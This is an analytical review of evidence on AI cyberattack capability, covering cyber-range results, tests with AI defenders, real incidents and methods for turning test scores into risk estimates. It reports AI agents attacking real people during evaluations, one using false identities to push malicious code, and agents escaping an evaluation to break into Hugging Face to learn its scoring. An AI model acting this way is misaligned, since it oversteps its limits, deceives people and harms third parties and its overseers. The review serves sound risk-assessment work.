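Trials with human participants measure how much a model helps a person, but some computer attacks need little human involvement. Evaluators can test these directly by giving an AI agent a starting point on a cyber range and letting it work on its own. By late 2026, they could also compare the results with several real intrusions in which AI carried out much of the attack.

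### What a cyber range leaves out

A range is a set of machines that run ordinary operating systems and business software, connected like the network of a company or a factory. The agent gets a goal, such as obtaining a protected file. It has to explore, find weaknesses, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails, so a range tests the whole chain of steps.

Most ranges have no active defense. AISI says its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. In a real company, someone who notices a strange login can disconnect the machine and reset the password.

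Simulated networks usually lack ordinary users. This can make an attack harder, because there are no employees to reuse passwords or open files they shouldn't. It can also make an attack easier, because the intruder doesn't have to sort through the forgotten machines and irrelevant data that build up over years of normal use.

Designers of simulated networks usually plant a route to the goal. The agent doesn't know the layout in advance, but if it is told to solve a challenge, it can reasonably guess that a solution exists. A real attacker may spend weeks on a network that has no weakness they can exploit.

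### The first ranges solved

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The models got further with larger computing budgets.

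In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, so most of the new model's lead came from the three attempts it finished.

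AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, again with no active defences. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to clear both of AISI's ranges, according to The Decoder. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this version solved the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

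| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

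With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about one time in five. The comparison on Zero Energy is much clearer, because three models from one company faced the same network and the results were all or nothing.

### Zero Energy

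AISI's hardest range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has strong security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

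In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had only a goal and had to work out everything else. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

This result is much stronger than the earlier ones because the designers planted no route for intruders and were trying to keep them out. But several other conditions limit what it implies about real networks.

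| Condition | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Applies to someone who has the model without safeguards, not to an ordinary customer |
| Automated protection but no security team | Overstates success where people would notice and respond |
| Extra access at the start, through a setup error | Better evidence about an attacker already inside than about breaking in |
| One Windows protection off, and no security updates from September 2026 onwards | Overstates success against a fully updated network |
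| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| One narrow goal | Doesn't show that the model could keep its access or cause damage |
| No internet access and no human help | Understates what a capable attacker could do with the model |

The safeguards matter most for judging today's risk from the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Safeguards don't help once an equally capable model has public weights. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, and that an attempt cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. AISI warns that its earlier comparisons of open and closed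 models don't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps.

The setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines, though they still had no login details. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. Security tests commonly start this way, and real criminals can sometimes buy such access. This starting point also makes the result easier to compare with AISI's earlier ranges, which started from initial network access by design. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

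GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on one network, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate there. Because the runs cover only that network, the interval does not apply to well-defended networks in general.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, covers more varied targets and uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the most difficult ("elite") ones. The same model had succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, but it failed at most of the medium and hard challenges here. Its higher success rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels are a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

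AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner could improve it. It says the result supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, but doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. The result is therefore a lower bound on the models' ability, but not on their success against a company whose staff are watching. Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result isn't an estimate of uplift.

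The low cost per attempt matters even if attempts succeed much less often on real networks. If one attempt in 20 worked on comparable real networks and each cost $168, a success would cost $3,360 on average. This figure excludes whatever the attacker loses by being caught.

### Tests with defenders present

When nobody is monitoring the network, a slow attack scores as well as a fast one. Suppose a security team has the same chance of stopping an intruder in every hour, and each model always takes its median time on Zero Energy. The chances of being stopped given below are invented.

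| Chance of being stopped each hour | GPT-6 Astra succeeds | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 42% | 73% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% |

The two models look equal on the simulated network, but the newer one could be far more dangerous against a company that monitors its network, because it finishes sooner. Only tests with defenders can measure the difference, and few exist.

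In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first ran an attacking AI agent on networks without a defender. They then added an AI defender that closed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack.

| Network | Without an AI defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Attacker reached every target | None, with the best defensive strategy |
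| 30 machines | Attacker reached every target | None, with the best defensive strategy |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines compromised | None |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines compromised | 45% fewer, and progress three times slower |

The paper's summary reports attacker success of 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. Those two ranges cover different sets of networks, so the paired results in the table are better evidence of the defenders' effect. They show that a defender can stop an attack completely on one network and only slow it on another.

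On the company network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did. But it then failed to replace stolen login details and locked itself out, and the attacker still compromised 11 of the 13 machines. The hourly figure in the invented calculation above is therefore the chance of stopping an intruder, which can be much lower than the chance of noticing one.

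The experiment probably overstates how well the defenders would do in practice, because they could change settings freely, while a real security team has to keep the business running. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an automated defence system, therefore scores collateral damage from the defence as well as how far the attacker gets. Some of the benefit in the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also came from closing weaknesses, which a well-run company might already have done. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell cybersecurity AI or cyber ranges, so an independent replication would be valuable. The attacking agents were also older than GPT-6 Astra.

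AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* tested models on a copy of AISI's own research platform, with the same monitoring as the live system. The models began with an ordinary researcher's access. One model linked five steps to reach other users' data through a previously unknown flaw, for less than £150. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the models' activity, but a more advanced system correctly flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials.

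The target, the flaw and the monitoring were all real, which makes this one of the strongest results about field conditions. But the staff had permitted the attack, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have responded to the alerts in time.

It also gave an example of the base-rate problem. Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but experienced engineers found many of them exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Checking the reports took so long that this method, though the easiest to start, used the most human time.

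### Tests that reached real systems

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a range exercise in July 2026 in which some of its agents attacked real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs and involved 19 separate actions. The tests allowed internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

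Unlike most incident reports, this one includes the number of runs in which nothing happened, so readers can calculate a rough rate. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, a rate of 21%. The other involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, a rate of 3%. Agents in later runs found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the nine cases weren't independent, and the 21% is much less certain than it would be if they were. Some agents had also received faulty instructions implying that the task had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

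In this incident, one reviewer was suspicious and said no, a human response that most ranges leave out. But AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant.

#### Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face that same month went further, because the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's evaluation got into the company's live systems. *BlueSTAR* describes them reaching internal computer clusters over a weekend.

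In its August 2026 investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

This is direct evidence that AI agents can break into a real company without anyone directing them to. It removes several doubts that apply to ranges, since nobody had built Hugging Face's network as a puzzle or guaranteed that it had a way in. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, so these were not the agents that later beat Zero Energy.

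But the incident can't supply a success rate. Dividing one break-in by 700 agents would be wrong because the agents shared information, and counting the break-in as one success in one attempt would ignore targets that agents may have tried and abandoned. The conditions were also unusual, because few criminals could run hundreds of copies of a leading company's models, and an ordinary criminal would have a different motive.

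Other developers had similar problems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. A model that can do original security research may still take an easier way in.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

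Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each intrusion campaign to choose the targets and approve the main stages. This share doesn't measure how much each part of the work mattered, so skilled people were still a bottleneck if the AI couldn't have succeeded without their part.

The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But checking a login is quick, so these errors probably delayed the attackers less than they would in biology, where a wrong instruction can waste weeks.

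The campaign took place about seven months before any model finished AISI's range, The Last Ones. The model used in the campaign could not have completed the range by itself, but it helped to break into real organisations because people directed it and needed only a few successes among 30 targets. A model's failure on a range is therefore poor evidence that attackers can't use it. Ranges that test a model alone can underestimate what people can do with its help, even when they overestimate what it can do by itself.

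Anthropic's account has weaknesses as evidence. The company first stated that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outside security specialists complained that it had published no technical traces others could use to check the story. Anthropic knew about the campaign, and could see it in detail that nobody else could, because the attackers used its service. An attacker running an open model on their own computers would leave no record with an AI company.

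### Threat reports from 2026

The NCSC's reports from autumn 2026 suggest that AI was making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. On September 22, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

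Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors with agent software originally meant for authorised security testing. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

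These reports don't necessarily conflict. Attacks may have increased between the reports, or attackers may have switched to AI without attacking more often. If there are 1,000 intrusions a month and the share using AI rises from 10% to 30%, there are 200 more AI-assisted intrusions but no more intrusions overall. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), however, the NCSC considers AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, though unlikely to change their goals. Such an increase would be volume uplift, which a test of success per attempt doesn't measure.

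The attacks described in the field reports also look less advanced than the results on Zero Energy. One reason is that attackers, according to the NCSC, are using cheap open models or illegally resold access, while AISI tested leading models without their safeguards. Attackers also have little reason to invent a method when an old one still works. The lack of original attacks in the NCSC's account is therefore weak evidence that models can't carry them out.

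### What incident records can show

A well-documented incident shows that an attack is possible in the real world, which no simulated network can fully establish. It can also reveal what the attackers needed, such as the human direction in the espionage campaign.

Reports of real intrusions can't show how often AI-assisted attacks happen unless someone also counts the failed attacks and the targets nobody attacked. Successful attacks may go undetected, and victims may not report the ones they find. Automated defences may block other attacks without anyone investigating. Investigators may also discover an intrusion without realising that AI helped, because a stolen password works the same way whether a person or an AI uses it.

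An incident record also cannot show what would have happened without AI. The group Anthropic described might have spied on the same organisations with more staff or more time, or it might have spied on fewer of them. Estimating uplift would require a comparison, such as between similar groups that gained access to AI at different times. Even then, the groups that adopted AI early might already have been the most capable.

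#### PromptLock

Some records misidentify who made an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that locks up files and demands payment). PromptLock was a research prototype that New York University researchers had uploaded to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware, while testing it. ESET had not seen it used in an attack and thought it might be a proof of concept, but many news reports treated it as the work of criminals.

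PromptLock was a real program, and it showed that a language model could run the stages of a ransomware attack. But the early reports identified no criminal or victim. Anyone who had counted it as an incident would have mistaken a laboratory demonstration for field evidence.

The attacks in the 2026 record on Hugging Face and on the people AISI's agents approached were real, but they came from evaluations. They belong in a count of harmful or potentially harmful AI behaviour, but counting them as criminal use would make criminals look more advanced than the evidence shows.

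### How often attackers exploit published flaws

Most published software flaws never appear in records of attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs et al., 2023) found signs of exploitation for 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%, in data from July 2016 to the end of 2022. A 2025 NIST white paper, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, cites a figure of about 5%.

The rate depends heavily on the standard of evidence. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that have a clear remedy and that attackers have used, according to reliable evidence. At the end of 2025 it had roughly 1,500 entries, about 0.5% of the more than 300,000 published flaws. The catalogue is meant to help organisations decide what to fix first, so its compilers have no reason to include every minor case.

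Either figure is a useful starting point when a flaw is newly announced and nothing else is known about it, but neither is the chance that a particular company will be attacked or that an attack will succeed. Flaws also vary widely around the average, since one that lets a stranger take over a popular product remotely is much more attractive to attackers than one that requires physical access.

In future, AI could make the rate look reassuring even as defenders face more attacks. Suppose attackers exploit 3,000 of the 50,000 flaws published in one year. If AI doubles the number of published flaws and attackers exploit 4,500 of them, the rate falls from 6% to 4.5% while the number of exploited flaws rises by half.

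Existing exploitation rates also count only exploitation that somebody noticed. Sensors are good at detecting attacks that send distinctive data over a network, but an attack that reads secrets from a shared processor may leave nothing for them to detect. For attacks of this kind, a lack of reported victims is therefore much weaker evidence that no exploitation occurred. The same applies to Cloudflare's search, which found no signs of exploitation.

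## Turning a demonstration into a risk estimate

Records of real attacks are available only after the harm is done, so anyone deciding whether to release a model has to estimate the risk beforehand, mostly from test results. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and all of them rely at some point on human judgment to estimate harm from test scores.

### Finding the step that AI makes cheaper

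*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed looking for the stages of an attack where AI would save the attacker the most resources. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing. They divided each attack into stages, from researching the target to achieving the goal. They used incident records and interviews with specialists to estimate which stages had required the most resources, then tested a model on tasks related to those stages.

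In a hypothetical case, an attack takes 100 working days, including 60 to find a software flaw and five to write deceptive emails. A model that does nine-tenths of the work of finding the flaw cuts the total to 46 days, while one that does nine-tenths of the email writing cuts it only to 95.5 days, however good the emails are.

Defenders can use this method to see where to expect change. The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is long out of date, but the results show why the choice of stage matters. The model succeeded at about 6% of tasks that involved exploiting flaws, which many AI tests concentrate on, and at 40% of tasks such as avoiding detection.

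However, a success rate doesn't measure how much a model saves an attacker. A model that completes 40% of tasks may save nothing if checking its work takes as long as doing the tasks by hand. The team acknowledges that estimates of each stage's cost are subjective. Its records also come from Google, so they may miss attackers who used other companies' models or ran their own.

### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

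A cheaper step matters only if it leads to more attacks or worse ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the effect by multiplying four numbers:

Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it. They based the figures for attacks without AI on past incidents and expert reviews. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they split it into steps and multiplied the probabilities of success at each step.

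The researchers tried not to count the same obstacle twice. For example, an attacker who is bad at evading detection will also be bad at installing malicious software. If the installation estimate already reflected this, they left evasion out or set its chance of success to 100%.

Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model to play five different specialists. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so someone whose estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% lower than a colleague's will get a total 37 times lower. In the study, the human specialists'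 estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated specialists' rationale was that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the decrease was a statistical artifact, because the estimates without AI allowed for rare, very large values that raised their average, while the simulated specialists' ranges were often narrower.

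The models assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions push the estimates up. The models may also miss rare catastrophic losses, which would push the estimates down. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They have a more modest hope that publishing the numbers will let experts see exactly where they disagree, and this seems justified.

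### Asking experts what a test score means

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, says that calculating risk directly from a model's capabilities would be better. Nobody yet knows how to do that, so the paper uses expert elicitation, a method borrowed from the nuclear industry. Experts make estimates alone, discuss them, then estimate again.

An earlier pilot shows how much a risk estimate depends on the experts' assumptions. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity specialists five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, the specialists imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed in creating malware. The researchers told them the chance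 without AI was 25%. Their estimates were 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The specialists worked in two groups, which disagreed. On the second-hardest puzzle, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, and the two remaining members of the other both said 33%. Measured from the 25% baseline, the first group expected about four times as much uplift. Its members thought many criminals lacked technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second group thought real malware development was much messier than puzzles.

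Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both groups already accepted that the model could solve them. A trial of people doing more realistic work might settle it. The discussions also made the estimates less independent. One specialist raised their estimate for that puzzle from 40% to 55% after talking to the group. Because so few people took part, the 40% to 65% range is better read as a record of a disagreement than as a measurement.

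### How well forecasters judged the biology trial

Active Site's laboratory trial gave researchers a rare chance to check expert judgment against a result. After the trial had started but before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median predictions for how many beginners would complete all three core tasks.

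| Group | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists may have overestimated beginners because they find the work easy themselves, though the survey didn't test this. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so the survey is only weak evidence that forecasting skill helps more than knowledge of the subject.

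The forecasters clearly expected too many people to succeed with AI, but whether they were wrong about uplift depends on how it is measured. Their medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, well above the top of the trial's margin of error, which is about 7 points. But they also imply a ratio of about 2.3, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the trial result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

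That seems a reasonable response to one inconclusive trial of models that were already being replaced. Respondents also said they would raise their estimates of outbreak risk, from a median of 0.3% to 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk. The increase may be smaller partly because the estimate includes laboratory accidents, which helping beginners would do little to change.

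Nobody can yet check these outbreak estimates. The survey scored people on how well they predicted a laboratory result, which doesn't prove they are right about the later steps to harm. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a lower initial outbreak risk, 0.18%, but their answers also varied widely.

### Ranking and reporting the evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, computer-based tests of models, trials of people doing real laboratory work, and incidents or near-misses. Single demonstrations, such as a transcript of a worrying conversation, have no tier of their own. They can prove that something is possible, but SecureBio sees them mainly as a way of presenting stronger evidence.

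The ranking assumes that each study is done well. A trial with too few people or the wrong tasks can miss a real effect, and a careful computer-based test may then be more informative. Even an incident might not show whether AI made the difference, because SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were almost capable without it.

The methods rank in mostly the same order by cost. SecureBio, which develops benchmarks itself, estimates that a new benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large trial costs millions. METR's higher figures for two leading benchmarks narrow that gap, but running an existing benchmark on a new model is still much cheaper than running another trial. Like METR, SecureBio therefore wants to use occasional trials to check which benchmarks are a good guide.

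To judge a test result, outsiders also need to know how the developer obtained it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 things that a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The list covers:

- the threat model the test relates to, with an example question
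- how the developer built and graded the test
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance
- the results, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people performed on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and whether anyone involved disagreed

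A developer should also say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before seeing the results. In the standard's hypothetical example, a beginner scores 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% probably can't give expert help at the bench, because answering the questions is easier than the real work. For the same reason, a higher score doesn't prove that a model can give such help, so the model needs more testing.

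STREAM assesses only how a test is reported. A developer could satisfy all 28 criteria with a badly designed test, as long as the report gave readers enough information to see its flaws. Developers can keep hazardous details private if an independent body has seen them and the report includes that body's statement. None of the criteria covers how likely an attacker is to complete the rest of the attack, so anyone estimating risk needs another source for that likelihood.

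### A worked estimate

In this invented case, an AI agent completes the hardest step of an attack in 80% of laboratory attempts. To estimate how many more real attempts would succeed with the agent, one needs four other numbers:

- f, the share of the laboratory success rate that survives in the field
- b, the chance that the same attackers would complete the hard step in the field without the agent, using the best other tools
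- r, the chance that they have everything else the attack requires before it starts
- g, the chance that they complete the remaining steps after the hard one

The two success rates are then:

P(success with AI) = 0.80 × f × r × g

P(success without AI) = b × r × g

Subtracting or dividing gives the uplift:

Difference = (0.80 × f − b) × r × g

Ratio = 0.80 × f ÷ b

| Input | Low uplift | Middle | High uplift |
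|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success that survives (f) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Hard step without AI (b) | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| Other prerequisites in place (r) | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Remaining steps completed (g) | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 0.5 | 18 | 234 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 8 | 40 |

Although none of the ranges is especially wide, the highest difference is more than 400 times the lowest. The highest difference could be even larger, because f can exceed 100% if laboratory conditions limited the agent. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If they are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of results fall between roughly 4 and 80 extra successes.

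The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory score, from 70% to 90% | 16 to 21 | 7 to 9 |
| Laboratory success that survives | 8 to 39 | 4 to 16 |
| Hard step without AI | 13 to 20 | 2.7 to 20 |
| Other prerequisites in place | 6 to 61 | 8 |
| Remaining steps completed | 11 to 32 | 8 |

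The difference depends most on the prerequisites, and the ratio depends most on the baseline without AI. The laboratory score is the only number anyone measured, but it affects the difference least and the ratio only slightly, so another hundred laboratory runs would hardly improve this estimate. The evaluators could improve it more by finding out how many attackers have the other prerequisites, or by running the test with people who don't have the agent.

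#### Counting an obstacle once

Suppose the evaluators set g at 35% partly because security staff might catch the attacker. They then halve f because the laboratory had no security staff, which counts the same obstacle twice and lowers the middle estimate from 18 extra successes to 8. They have also applied the second discount only to attackers with AI, although security staff might catch attackers without AI too.

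To avoid this, evaluators can list the obstacles first and assign each to a single input. The input f would cover only what makes the hard step more difficult in the field, such as unfamiliar software, while the risk of getting caught later would belong to g. The baseline, b, has to reflect field conditions too. If evaluators measured b in a laboratory but discounted the AI result for field conditions, they would underestimate uplift.

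#### Adding the number of attempts

The calculation so far assumes that AI doesn't change how many people attack. At the middle values, 100 attempts a year produce about 0.3 successes without AI and 2.1 with it. If cheaper attacks also triple the number of attempts, the number of successes with AI rises to 6.3. The extra attempts add about 4.2 successes, while the agent's help with the original 100 adds about 1.8. The threefold increase is as much a guess as the other inputs, and it can't be estimated from laboratory scores.

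### Whether to wait for field evidence

When estimates are this uncertain, the default matters. Some people would give a demonstration little weight until there is evidence from real conditions. According to SecureBio, critics of biology benchmarks say the tests miss the obstacles that actually stop attackers, so only trials in real laboratories can show whether AI raises the risk. The forecasting survey partly supports them, since most respondents expected AI to help beginners more than it did. Acting on every alarming demonstration would also be expensive and keep useful tools from defenders and scientists.

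SecureBio replies that these critics rarely consider the harm that could come from waiting for stronger evidence. Large trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, and the strongest evidence would be an actual attack. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, SecureBio considers missing a dangerous ability much worse than raising a false alarm.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their safety tests, such as that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones and that the evaluators got the model's best performance. Outside experts would review the list, and development of a high-risk system would stop unless the assumptions were very likely to hold. But Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified. If regulators applied this rule strictly today,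 it could halt most work on advanced models, whatever the tests found.

Publishing the assumptions is a good idea even if you reject the automatic halt. In the worked estimate, it would show readers that the answer depends mainly on a guess about prerequisites.

Neither default makes much sense unless we know what the precaution costs. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, each success does $10 million of damage, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would prevent half of the extra successes. At the middle values, there are 18 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, so the safeguard prevents about $9 million of damage a year, slightly less than it costs. But the average over the whole range is about 26 per 1,000, because the high values raise it. At that rate, the safeguard prevents about $13 million of damage a year, more than it costs. A decision-maker who used only the middle values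 would wrongly reject the safeguard, and the error would be larger if some successes were catastrophic.

A demonstration alone is a poor guide to the size of the risk, as those who would wait for better evidence point out. But the risk could be larger or smaller than it appears, and a safeguard with few drawbacks can be worthwhile even if the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. The case for waiting is strongest when the precaution is burdensome, better evidence will arrive soon and little can go wrong in the meantime.

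### How companies decide that a model has crossed a threshold

The leading companies usually describe dangerous abilities in words and then judge whether a model has them, rather than calculating expected damage. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered how to draw out a model's abilities, how often to test them and when to halt development.

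OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it gives beginners "meaningful" help creating known threats. It reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. An internal group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI (2026) says this framework remains the foundation of its approach, alongside a newer document written to meet legal requirements.

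In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold to a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. OpenAI tightened security, monitored all of the model's work as an agent and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls.

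OpenAI therefore acted before it had shown that Astra was above the threshold, because it couldn't show that Astra was below it. AISI's results on its hardest simulated network, which supported the Critical rating, came out almost four months later. Waiting for them would have left Astra under weaker controls until then. This is one case, and companies have less reason to publicise precautions that proved unnecessary.

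It also shows how much discretion a framework can leave. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The August announcement describes a pause in some activities and doesn't mention that condition.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broad assessment that identifies risks, analyses the model's abilities and ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that in April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels, which lead to assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. With both kinds of level, the company can respond to weaker evidence with a milder measure instead of having to choose between doing nothing and treating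 the risk as critical.

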